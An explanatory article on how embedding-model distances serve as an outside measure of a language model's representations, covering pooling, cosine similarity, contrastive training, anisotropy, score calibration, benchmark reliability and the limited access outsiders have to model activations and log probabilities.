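# Using text-embedding distances as an outside measure of what a language model represents

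## What does it mean to measure a model's representations from outside?

A large language model is a program that turns text into lists of numbers, changes those numbers through a series of layers, and uses the final ones to predict what comes next. Researchers call the numbers along the way the model's internal representations. They often want to know which texts get similar representations. For example, they may ask whether the model represents two differently worded requests in nearly the same way, or whether it represents a true statement very differently from a false one.

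The direct way to measure a model's representations is to open the model and compare them. That takes access to the model's weights (the billions of learned values that define it), which the companies behind many of the strongest models do not publish. Researchers often instead run the same texts through a separate program, an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that one can treat as a direction in space. They then take the distances between those vectors as a measure of how the original model, called the target model, organises the texts.

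### One sentence through two models

Take the sentence "The lawyer saved the author." A language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose it gets six, five words and a full stop. Each token receives a starting vector, and the layers then revise these vectors one after another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, lay out the standard design. A layer first runs attention, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and then a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector separately. It adds both results to the vector it started from:

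new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The new vector is the token's activation at that layer, which many papers call a hidden state. In most current language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations for "lawyer" contain nothing about the saving, but those for the full stop can include information from the whole sentence.

A language model produces many numbers even for a short sentence. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) uses eight fairly small models, with 28 to 42 layers and vectors of 3,072 to 5,120 numbers. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a six-token sentence about a lawyer produces 192 activations, or 786,432 numbers.

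None of those 192 vectors is *the* representation of the sentence, so a researcher has to choose a layer and a way to handle the tokens. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) names two common ways, reading the last token or averaging over the tokens of a response. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that the average captures meaning better than any single token for text the model itself generates.

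The method of combining token vectors into one sentence vector can change the result. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, a very large model whose weights anyone can download. They either averaged the vectors of a sentence's last few tokens or joined them end to end. Averaging produced a stronger match between sentences with the same meaning, and a weaker match between sentences with the same grammar, than joining them did, plausibly because averaging discards word order.

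A language model's final activation at the last token is trained to predict the next token, not to summarize the text, even though that token comes after all the others. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sentences, one in which a merger has gone through and the chief executive announces that the deal is done, and another in which a patient is stable and the surgeon announces that the procedure is done. Just before the word "done", the likely next word is much the same in both, so the two activations may be close together even though one sentence is about business and the other about surgery. This argument is based on how models are trained, not on a measurement, but it explains why people who want one good vector per text usually don't take it straight from an ordinary language model.

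They use an embedding model, which turns a whole text, such as the sentence about the lawyer, into one vector. Its internal structure may closely resemble a language model's, and it often started as one. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reviews ways to convert a language model into an embedding model. One is to train it further on artificial examples of related and unrelated texts. Another is to let its attention run in both directions and then train it briefly. A third, which needs no training, is to ask the model to compress the sentence into one word and read the activation at the end of the request.

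A purpose-built embedding model is trained specifically to give related texts nearby vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. Embedding distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Many embedding models learn from pairs of sentences, and *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) suggests that a word on its own may therefore be unfamiliar input for them.

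### A modest sense of "represents"

Philosophers have complained that machine learning uses the word "representation" for nearly anything that happens between input and output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, but it represents only the streets because a person finding their way uses it only for the streets.

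Work with distances needs only a much weaker sense of "represents". In this sense, a model represents a property if somebody could recover the property from its activations. It represents a set of texts in a certain arrangement if its activations put some of them close together and others far apart. To test for a property, researchers train a probe, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes as typically a linear classifier or a shallow neural network that predicts a feature from activations. To test for an arrangement, they compare distances. Neither test shows that the model uses what the researcher found. In Yetman's terms, both test only the condition about information, which the ink also meets.

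*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the vector, or whatever else inside the system does the encoding, and the content is the thing in the world that the vehicle stands for. Two systems could represent the same contents with quite different vehicles. An embedding model at its best tracks what texts are about, so the distances it gives don't establish how the target model arranges its activations, which are vehicles.

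### Three claims that one distance has to support

Suppose an embedding model puts two texts close together. People use that small distance to support at least three different claims:

1. The two texts are related in meaning.
2. The target model answers them in related ways.
3. The target model's activations for them lie close together.

The claim about meaning concerns only the texts, so no discovery about the target model could refute it. The claims about answers and activations could be true of one model and false of another. It's easy to move from the claim about meaning to the claim about activations without noticing, because people call the texts "close" in both cases.

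Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, wrote 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and altered each in several ways. "The author was saved by the lawyer" changes the grammar but keeps the meaning, while "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the grammar but reverses who saved whom. They ran the sentences through four language models (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon) and computed cosine similarities between the activations. In all four models, the original sentence was closer to the one with the *reversed* meaning than to the one with the same meaning. The effect was weakest in Llama 2, but even there they estimate a 77 to 91 per cent chance that a randomly chosen set of sentences would show it. About 120 people also rated pairs of sentences for similarity, and they clearly judged the sentences with the same meaning to be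 more alike.

"The lawyer saved the author" and "The author was saved by the lawyer" mean almost the same thing, but in these four models their activations are further apart than those for two sentences that contradict each other about who was saved. An embedding model that tracked meaning perfectly would place the active and passive versions very close together. That distance would accurately reflect the meaning of the texts, but it would be misleading as a measure of how these four models represent them.

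This result may not generalise to current models. The models tested are old and small by now, and Denning and colleagues deliberately left out models with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a second experiment, they did find information about roles in some of BERT's attention heads, the components that set how much each token draws on the others, but they found little sign of it in the activations of any of the models. Other layers and averaged activations gave the same result, so it did not depend on the choice of layer or on reading a single token.

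Acevedo and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result with DeepSeek-V3. They paired sentences such as "We must carefully observe the rules" with paraphrases such as "The rules must be followed with care", and tested whether sentences that were neighbours in their original wording were still neighbours in paraphrase. They mostly were not in the early layers, but they were in the central layers, and the match weakened again at the last layer. In a more direct test using the best layer, the correct paraphrase was among the three nearest candidates 85 per cent of the time.

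I don't think the two studies conflict, but they set tasks of very different difficulty.

"Close" always means closer than something else, so the result depends on the other texts in the set, as well as on the layer. In the DeepSeek-V3 test, the alternatives to a paraphrase were sentences on other subjects, while the alternative to the passive sentence about the lawyer was made of the same words.

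The claim about answers can also be true without the claim about activations being true. A model asked who was saved may well reply "the author" for both the active and the passive version. Denning and colleagues chose not to ask, because a model can get such a question right through shallow shortcuts, so they could not have inferred from a correct reply how the activations were arranged.

### Embedding the inputs or embedding the outputs

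Write E(x) for the vector that an embedding model gives to text x. The distance between two prompts x and y is then

d(x, y) = 1 − cos(E(x), E(y))

This formula does not include the target model, so replacing that model, or retraining it to treat the two prompts in opposite ways, does not change the distance. Using the distance to describe a particular model therefore assumes that the model arranges texts roughly as the embedding model does. That assumption may be reasonable, but the distance provides no evidence for it. *HAMMER* (2025), a proposal for training language models by reinforcement learning, avoids the assumption by averaging the target model's own activations. It warns that outside embeddings "may be misaligned with the backbone model's internal representations."

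Now give one prompt x to two models, M and N, and embed their answers:

d(M(x), N(x)) = 1 − cos(E(M(x)), E(N(x)))

This number depends on the models because they wrote the texts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to 189,925 responses and 703 pairs of models. Three embedding models ranked the pairs in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92, so the ranking is not just a result of which embedding model the researchers chose.

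Embedding distances between answers are evidence about the answers. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) uses them to follow how discussions among language models develop, and checks them against the judgments of two other language models that read the discussion text without seeing the distances. This is a sensible way to test whether the distances track meaning, but it doesn't show what the activations looked like while the models were writing.

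### The precedent in cognitive science

Psychologists have long had to study meanings they cannot observe. Since the late 1990s they have used word vectors, which rest on the idea that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019), in *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective*, give a toy example in which "physician" occurs near "patient", "hospital" and "medicine" 4, 5 and 3 times, and "doctor" occurs near them 10, 10 and 7 times. The two words never occur together, but the cosine between their vectors of counts is 0.995. Similarities between vectors built from real text correlate at around 0.8 with people's ratings of word similarity, about as well as people agree with one another.

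The linguist Magnus Sahlgren objected that such vectors capture only "the meanings that are in the text", not those in our heads or out in the world. Günther and colleagues reply that the vectors belong to a serious theory of how people learn meanings and predict behaviour on a wide range of tasks. They also grant that good predictions support a description of what a system computes, but not necessarily of how it does so. The same limit applies when an embedding model stands in for a language model.

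The other classic tool is word association, in which researchers give people a cue word and record what comes to mind. *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* applies this method to language models. Associations are the subject's own outputs, whereas word vectors describe the inputs. The vectors come from text that other people wrote and are the same for every subject.

Schiekiera and colleagues adopt both the method and its reasoning. For 5,000 nouns, they had eight models pick the two most related words out of 16, or freely produce five associations, and built a map of similarities from the responses. They then built a second map from the models' activations for the same words, which psychologists can't do with a speaker. The two maps matched in part, and matched better for the picking task. The nearest equivalent in people is indirect. Nishida, Blanc and colleagues (2021),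 in *Behavioral correlates of cortical semantic representations modeled by word vectors*, used word vectors to model meanings in the brain and then had to ask whether the result captured what people perceive.

### Why not read the activations?

Researchers who prefer the outside measure give three reasons. First, they often have no access to the weights, so they cannot read the activations. Second, activations differ with architecture and version. A vector of 3,072 numbers from one model has no obvious counterpart among the 5,120 of another, and *Delta Activations* (2025) notes that comparing models built on different bases requires a representation that does not depend on the model. Third, fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, changes the activations that a given sentence produces. The first reason is decisive for closed models. When the weights are available, activations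 can be more convenient. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) prefers them because the model computes them anyway, while an outside embedding model needs extra passes. The changes from fine-tuning are a nuisance for researchers who want a stable map of texts, but they are what researchers need to measure if they want to know what the training did to the model.

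## How is an embedding distance computed and made interpretable?

Computing an embedding distance turns two texts into one number, and most of the difficulty in interpreting that number comes from the steps in between. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes those steps for a Google model small enough to run on a phone. The model also handles images, audio and video, but it needs only 271 million of its 744 million weights for text alone.

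### From two texts to one number

The researcher first decides what counts as one text, which may be a sentence, a prompt or a whole answer. EmbeddingGemma 2 splits the text into tokens and gives each a starting vector of 512 numbers, which 24 layers then revise. Attention runs in both directions, so each token's vector can draw on the tokens before and after it. The model then averages the token vectors into one, a step known as pooling. A learned matrix turns the average into a vector of 768 numbers, which the model scales to length 1.

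Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1*, a family of embedding models with up to 27 billion weights, instead pools by keeping only the last token's vector, which Microsoft has trained to represent the whole text.

The last step compares two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product, found by multiplying the vectors' first numbers together, then their second numbers, and so on, and adding the results. ‖u‖ is the length of u. Embedding distance is 1 minus this cosine, so it runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. Without dividing by the vectors' lengths, a long vector could have a high score with almost any other vector. Parupudi (2026) points out in *Magnitude Matters* that a vector's length can depend on how long a sentence is or how common its words are, neither of which reliably indicates meaning.

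### How training puts related texts close together

Nothing in these steps guarantees that related texts get nearby vectors. That comes from contrastive training, which uses pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Each training batch holds many pairs. For the question qᵢ, its own passage pᵢ is the right match, and the passages of the other questions serve as wrong ones. The standard loss, InfoNCE, is

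loss for qᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(qᵢ, pᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(qᵢ, pⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every passage in the batch, including the right one, and τ is a small positive number called the temperature. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right passage, and training changes the weights to push it towards 1.

Suppose there are only two passages, and the right one has a cosine of 0.8 with the question and the wrong one 0.6. At τ = 0.1 the fraction is 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If both cosines rise by 0.1, the loss stays the same, because the change cancels out of the fraction. InfoNCE therefore depends on the gap between right and wrong passages, not on the overall level of the cosines. At τ = 0.01 a gap of 0.05 is enough to lift the fraction above 0.99, so a model can reach a very low loss while giving nearly every pair a high cosine. E5, a widely used embedding model, seems to do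 this. Its developers trained it at a temperature of 0.01, and *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) reports that it gives a cosine of at least 0.8 to 82.6 per cent of the sentence pairs in a standard test set. People rated only 24.5 per cent of those pairs that similar.

Google's team adds terms that do affect the level. One is the average squared dot product between vectors of texts that don't belong together, which is smallest when the vectors are at right angles (cosine 0). The team also adds hard negatives, which are wrong passages that look like the right one.

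The choice of training pairs determines which texts count as related. EmbeddingGemma 2 learned from questions paired with their answers, web searches paired with pages that satisfy them, and sentences paired with others of similar meaning. A small distance can therefore reflect any of these relationships, even when the two texts don't mean the same thing.

This training now usually starts from a language model. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual conversion, which is to remove the part that predicts the next token, pool the last layer's activations, and train with InfoNCE. EmbeddingGemma 2 began as a Gemma 4 language model. NVIDIA's *Llama‑Embed‑Nemotron‑8B Text Embedding Model Ranks First on Multilingual MTEB Leaderboard* (2025) describes an embedding model made from Llama-3.1-8B, and Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small*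 (2026) describes one made from a small Qwen model. Some embedding models also learn to reproduce the vectors of other embedding models. EmbeddingGemma 2 was trained on roughly 2.9 trillion tokens, about 2.3 trillion of them in stages where it mainly learned to reproduce the vectors of Gemini Embedding 2, a larger Google model.

The "outside" measure is therefore an internal state of a different model. How much that model differs from the target depends on the target. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models in the word-association study by Schiekiera and colleagues, shares an ancestor with NVIDIA's embedding model, so the two may agree for reasons that would not hold for a Claude or GPT model. Even an embedding model made from the target may not preserve what the target represents, because contrastive training can erase differences between models. Chan and colleagues made embedding models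 from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from a version trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. These embedding models scored 59.85 and 59.79 on the same benchmark, so no one could tell from the scores alone that the reinforcement learning had happened. But the differences do not always vanish. Between a smaller Qwen model and its fine-tuned version, the score fell from 53.50 to 41.47.

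### Three vectors and a shared direction

Take three invented texts whose vectors have only three numbers each:

a = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
b = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
c = (0.8, 0, 0.6)

The vectors for a, b and c all have length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product. It is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for a and b, and 0.64 for a and c, so b is clearly closer to a than c is. Now suppose that the embedding model adds the same vector, (0, 0, 3), to every text. The cosines become 0.996 and 0.981. The gap between them shrinks from 0.32 to 0.015, although the three texts are as different as before.

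| What happens to the vectors | cosine of a and b | cosine of a and c |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Add (0, 0, 3) to each | 0.996 | 0.981 |
| Subtract (0, 0, 3) again | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Instead, set the third number of each to zero | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Instead, subtract the average of the three vectors | 0.74 | −0.89 |

A shared component can also change how pairs rank by similarity. Suppose a fourth text is at (0.8, 0, −0.6). It and c both start with a cosine of 0.64 with a. Adding the shared component raises the fourth text's cosine with a to 0.980 and c's to 0.981.

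Researchers call this crowding anisotropy, meaning that the vectors lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. Real embeddings can be nearly as crowded as the invented ones. *Beyond Coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, gives a median cosine of 0.833 between two arbitrary papers. The median fell to −0.010 after the researchers subtracted the average vector, removed the strongest remaining direction and rescaled each dimension. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025) reports that, in its job descriptions, the common vector accounts for over 90 per cent of each vector's length. In the invented example, the figure for a is 95 per cent.

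Reading a language model's activations directly doesn't avoid this problem, because they have it too. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) recounts that Ethayarajh found in 2019 that average cosines approached 1 in the upper layers of early language models, and that Timkey and van Schijndel later traced much of the effect to a few "rogue dimensions". These are single positions in the vector with values large enough to dominate the cosine.

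Subtracting the common part removes the distortion in the example because (0, 0, 3) is known exactly. In practice, a researcher has to estimate the common part by averaging the vectors of many texts. An average over just a, b and c contains much of what distinguishes them, and subtracting it changes the cosine of a and c to −0.89. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, estimated the common part from 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences. They found that an embedding model's average vector is often long, and nearly the same across languages and prompts.

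Ren and colleagues compared two corrections. One subtracts the average vector, and the other removes everything that lies along its direction. Removing the direction is less sensitive to errors in the estimated average, because an error in its length makes no difference. But it also deletes any real content a text has in that direction. This happens to c in the table, whose cosine with a ends at 0.80 instead of 0.64. Ren and colleagues expect such losses to be small in vectors with hundreds of dimensions. When they removed the direction from 38 embedding models, classification clearly improved in 29 and clearly worsened in none. The gains were under one percentage point in the models they examined closely. They had also deliberately added models with a long average vector to the sample, so the count overstates how often the method helps.

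Ren and colleagues also tried full whitening, which rescales the vectors until they vary equally in every direction. It lowered the scores of all five models they tested by 0.64 to 5.18 percentage points, so some of the unevenness must carry useful information. When measuring distances, removing one shared direction is a reasonable default, but whitening needs a specific justification.

### What a score of 0.8 means

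If embeddings spread evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine near 0, typically within about 0.04 of it for vectors of 768 numbers. In real models, the average can be well above 0. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between two random texts equals the squared length of the average vector. Using Wikipedia sentences, Ren and colleagues measured the average vector's length as 0.85 for one version of E5 and 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and popular model. Random pairs of these sentences therefore have average cosines of about 0.72 in E5 and 0.04 in all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

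So a cosine of 0.75 would be ordinary in the first model but unusually high in the second. To interpret a raw score, a researcher needs a baseline of the same model's cosines for many unrelated pairs of the same kind of text. Two prompts that begin with the same long instruction will score as similar whatever comes after it, so the prompts in the unrelated pairs should begin with it too. The researcher can then report where a pair falls among the unrelated ones, for example above 99 per cent of them.

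Tacheny shows how much goes wrong without this. Tacheny ran six embedding models on the STS Benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5, rescaled here to 0 to 1. For each model, Tacheny then fitted a rising curve on separate training pairs to convert the model's cosines to the human scale.

| Model | Rank correlation with human ratings | Pairs with cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of those that people also rate at least 0.8 | The same share after conversion |
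|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

Of the six models, e5-base agrees best with people about how to rank pairs, but its raw scores are among the worst when taken literally. The conversion curve only rises, so it doesn't change any rankings, and nearly all of the improvement comes from putting the same scores on a better scale. That scale is specific to the people who gave the ratings. On two other datasets, whose ratings were collected under different instructions, the converted scores no longer matched human judgments, although the six models remained comparable with one another. None of the six is adapted from a large language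 model, so this year's leading models may behave somewhat differently.

Without human ratings, the easy option is to use ranks, such as "b is closer to a than c is" or a list of a text's ten nearest neighbours. Ranks stay the same under any increasing change of scale, but they still depend on the model. Any two of Tacheny's six models ordered two sentence pairs in opposite ways in between 8.0 and 14.8 per cent of comparisons.

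Parupudi proposes replacing the cosine with formulas that keep information about vector length, and reports smaller errors against human labels on paraphrase and inference tasks, but no significant gain on two benchmarks of finer meaning. For vectors of length 1, one of these formulas reduces to s/(2 − s), where s is the cosine. Its value rises with s, so it can correct the scale of the scores but not their order.

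Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proposes a measure that can rank pairs of texts differently from the cosine. It gives two vectors a perfect score whenever their numbers rise and fall in the same pattern across positions. Across 11 embedding models, it correlated better with human ratings than the cosine did. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) suggests that measures based on such patterns help when a model's vectors are crowded together, where they beat the cosine by keeping a few large dimensions from dominating the score. There is less reason to replace the cosine when a model's vectors are already well spread.

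### Choices that move the result

Many embedding models are designed for input that begins with an instruction, which is easy to overlook. Google's *Embeddings*, the documentation for its commercial models, recommends "task: sentence similarity | query:" before each text for comparing meanings, and a different instruction for clustering. For search, it prescribes one format for queries and another for documents, so the same sentence, embedded once in each format, may not be at distance 0 from itself. Microsoft specifies an instruction for queries but none for documents. Anyone comparing prompts with each other should use the same instruction for all of them and report it, because a different instruction would give different distances.

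An instruction may not always help. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested 25 embedding models with and without instructions. For each pair of matching texts, such as a sentence and its translation, they counted how many of the ten nearest neighbours the two texts shared. Models with more shared neighbours generally did better at the task. Instructions raised the rank correlation between shared neighbours and task performance from 0.89 to 0.95 for one set of science questions, but slightly lowered it for most of the other datasets.

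Long texts cause two problems. First, they can exceed the model's input limit. Gemini Embedding 2 accepts 8,192 tokens (its predecessor accepted 2,048) and drops the rest without warning, so two long transcripts that differ only at the end could get identical embeddings. Second, a single embedding can mix a text's topics together. The average of a contract and a recipe lies between law and cooking, and may be close to neither. Splitting a text into chunks helps, but the researcher must then decide how to combine them. Tacheny embedded longer texts sentence by sentence and gave more weight to sentences near the text's overall average, which favours the main topic over a single odd remark. If the odd remark is the point of the study, comparing the closest or the most distant chunks would be better.

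Passing a plain list of strings can also produce unintended embeddings. Google's older model returns one vector per string, but the newer one merges the list into a single vector unless the user wraps each string separately.

### How good are embedding models?

Human similarity ratings are the most direct check, and the rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 in Tacheny's table are respectable. The usual benchmark, MTEB (Massive Text Embedding Benchmark), is broader and averages scores over tasks such as search, classification, clustering and matching translations. Its multilingual extension, *MMTEB*, has more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages, and similarity ratings are only one of its ten task categories. A high overall score therefore mainly shows that a model is useful for search and sorting. A researcher who needs a measure of meaning should look at the similarity and clustering scores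 separately.

Future AGI's *Best Embedding Models in 2026 on the Live MTEB Leaderboard*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation tools, lists the standings on 14 October 2026. Microsoft's largest Harrier model led the multilingual board with an average of 74.27, followed by KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, then NVIDIA's Llama-based model, then Qwen3-Embedding-8B (70.58) and Google's gemini-embedding-001 (68.37). A closed model called ingot-8b-r3 led the English board with 75.98. EmbeddingGemma 2 scored 61.36 on the multilingual tasks, which is good for its size.

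Small gaps between these numbers mean little. The third-placed model on the English board had a higher average than the second, because the board doesn't rank by average. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) reports more generally that rankings depend heavily on how the scores are combined, and that no model leads on every task. Some models were also trained on data from the benchmark's tasks. Future AGI reports that 95 per cent of the English tasks were new to Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 48 per cent were new to QZhou-Embedding, which has the higher average (75.97 to 75.23). For the multilingual tasks, The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* lists the share of new tasks as 78 per cent for Harrier and 99 per cent for NVIDIA's model.

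This overlap seems to affect benchmark rankings. Hugging Face's *mDenseOn with the mLateOn*, a post by developers of competing search models, reports that nearly every model that uses a single vector per text fell in a search benchmark's ranking after they removed test items that overlapped with the developers' own training data. Their own model, which uses several vectors per text, stayed first. They had an interest in that result, but they had also removed the overlap that would have helped them most.

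An embedding model with a good average benchmark score can still make particular errors of meaning, such as missing a "not". The score also doesn't show whether a *target model* arranges texts in the same way, since no task in the benchmark measures a target model's internal representations.

### Does the measure itself stay the same?

One reason for preferring embeddings to activations is that activations change from version to version, but embedding models have versions too. Google states that the vectors of gemini-embedding-001 and Gemini Embedding 2 are incompatible, and that users who switch must embed all their data again. Both models produce 3,072 numbers by default, so software can still compute a cosine between an old vector and a new one, but the result is meaningless because the same position in the two vectors stands for different things. Schechter Vera and colleagues mention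 methods for translating one model's vectors into another's, but these add error. Old thresholds are useless even after all the data has been embedded again, as a user noted in the OpenAI forum thread *New embedding models and API updates* when OpenAI released new models alongside an existing one.

Users of a commercial service can't always keep using an old version. OpenAI gave users of its early embedding models until 4 January 2024 to move to text-embedding-ada-002. OpenAI still sells that model but now labels it an older one on its *text-embedding-ada-002* page. In 2026 a forum post titled *Deprecation notice* relayed a long list of OpenAI models due for shutdown, with a correction that text-embedding-3-small was not among them. If a model were withdrawn, a study that relied on it could never be repeated exactly, and a series of measurements made with it over several years would have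 a break.

A downloaded embedding model avoids this. Harrier, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and EmbeddingGemma 2 all have public weights, so a researcher who keeps a copy can apply the same measure to future target models. Keeping the weights alone doesn't guarantee identical distances. Microsoft warns of "negligible but non-zero" differences in performance between versions of the surrounding software, and compressing EmbeddingGemma 2's weights to four bits each lowers its multilingual score from 61.36 to about 60.9. Shortening the vectors has a larger effect. On MTEB, gemini-embedding-001 scores 68.16 with 2,048 numbers per text and 63.31 with 128. Researchers who want comparable distances later should therefore save the software version, numerical precision, vector length and instruction along with the weights.

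## Who can read a model's activations, and at what cost?

For most of the strongest models, only the developer can read the activations. Outsiders work with whatever the developer's service returns, which in late 2026 is often just text.

### Text and token probabilities

A researcher with the least access can only send the model text and get text back. That is enough to compare answers, for example by embedding them, but it doesn't show which other answers the model came close to giving. The researcher may not see everything the model wrote either, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, notes that Claude's own interface can return this reasoning as a summary.

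Answers also vary from run to run, because the model picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature lets users reduce the randomness, but the newest models restrict it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any value below 1. Researchers who study answers therefore need to collect several per prompt, or they may mistake chance variation for a difference between the prompts.

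The next level of access adds token probabilities. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some services return the logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities. These can distinguish prompts that get the same answer. For example, a model may answer "yes" to two questions, with a probability of 0.99 for one and 0.55 for the other. Without log probabilities, a researcher has to estimate these numbers by asking each question many times and counting the answers. A thousand answers are enough to estimate a probability near 0.5 to within about three percentage points, but a token with a one-in-a-million chance will almost certainly not appear among them.

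The main providers have cut back access to log probabilities in their newer models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log probabilities unless reasoning is switched off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that, so among these newer models only the lighter GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return log probabilities. Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores requests for them and always leaves that field empty.

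Google's position is less clear. J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that log probabilities worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models. According to a reply, this is intended, and the 3.X models no longer return them. Google's documentation is consistent with this. One English version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes an option for returning the log probabilities of the top candidate tokens, but the Japanese version, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, whose sample code uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, does not include it.

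None of these services gives users access to activations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's supported features, such as streaming, function calling and image input, and nothing on the list returns an internal state.

### Can output probabilities reveal the activations?

Output probabilities do carry some information about the activations that produced them. In *How Much Internal Structure Leaks Through a Language Model's Outputs?*, an independent researcher tried to measure how much, using GPT-2, a small open model in which one can check the guess against the real activations. The researcher ran 100 short texts through it, 1,539 tokens in all, and computed three numbers from the output scores at each token. One was the entropy,

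H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where p(t) is the probability of token t. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it strongly favours one. The other two were the skewness and the variance of the scores. A linear regression then used the three numbers to predict the activations' first principal component, which is each activation's position along the single direction in which they vary most.

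The rank correlation between predicted and actual positions was 0.36 at the bottom of the model, 0.50 at layer 6 and 0.65 at layer 11 of 12. Later layers are probably easier to predict because GPT-2 computes its output scores directly from the final activation.

The post greatly overstates its result when it concludes that about 40 per cent of the variance in the model's "internal representational structure" is recoverable. That figure is roughly 0.65 squared, and it concerns only one direction in a 768-dimensional space. Two texts can match along that direction and still be far apart in the others, so the result doesn't show which texts the model represents similarly.

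The method would also be hard to use on a closed model, because it needs scores for the whole vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2), and services that return probabilities typically list only the top few. The researcher gives a 60 per cent chance that the method would reach a correlation of 0.4 on a closed model, but only the developer could check, because computing the correlation requires the model's activations. The experiment is thin evidence because it covers only one very old model, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models.

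### An embedding service returns another model's vectors

Some vendors of chat models also sell embeddings, but a separate model produces them, so the vector for a prompt is not what the chat model computed when it read the prompt.

OpenAI's technical reference lists three model names that its embedding service accepts, and none of them is a chat model. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* adds that the two newer models lack information about events after September 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the embedding models contain no information about it, while OpenAI's current chat models will have been trained on a lot of text about it. The distance the service gives between "ChatGPT" and "a talking computer program" therefore can't be a distance between GPT-6 activations.

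Google's embedding model is easier to confuse with its chat models, because the company's announcement, reposted for developers in Loeber's *Gemini Embedding 2*, describes it as "built on the Gemini architecture". Two models with the same architecture can have entirely different weights. Even if Google started from a chat model's weights, training them to produce embeddings would have changed them.

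Anthropic's documentation page *Embeddings* states that the company has no embedding model of its own and refers customers to Voyage AI, a subsidiary of the database company MongoDB. A researcher who follows that advice and embeds Claude prompts gets vectors from Voyage AI's model, not from Claude.

### Downloadable weights

Anyone with suitable hardware can read every activation of an open-weight model. They can also change an activation and see how the output changes, and compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if some number inside the model changed slightly.

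*ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to compare 239 open-weight models. For each model, it calculated how much each word in 1,200 multiple-choice questions contributed to the model's score for each possible answer. Two models can pick the same answer while relying on different words, and comparing only their answers would miss this difference. The paper then used these word contributions to predict which pairs of models had a documented relationship, such as one being fine-tuned from the other.

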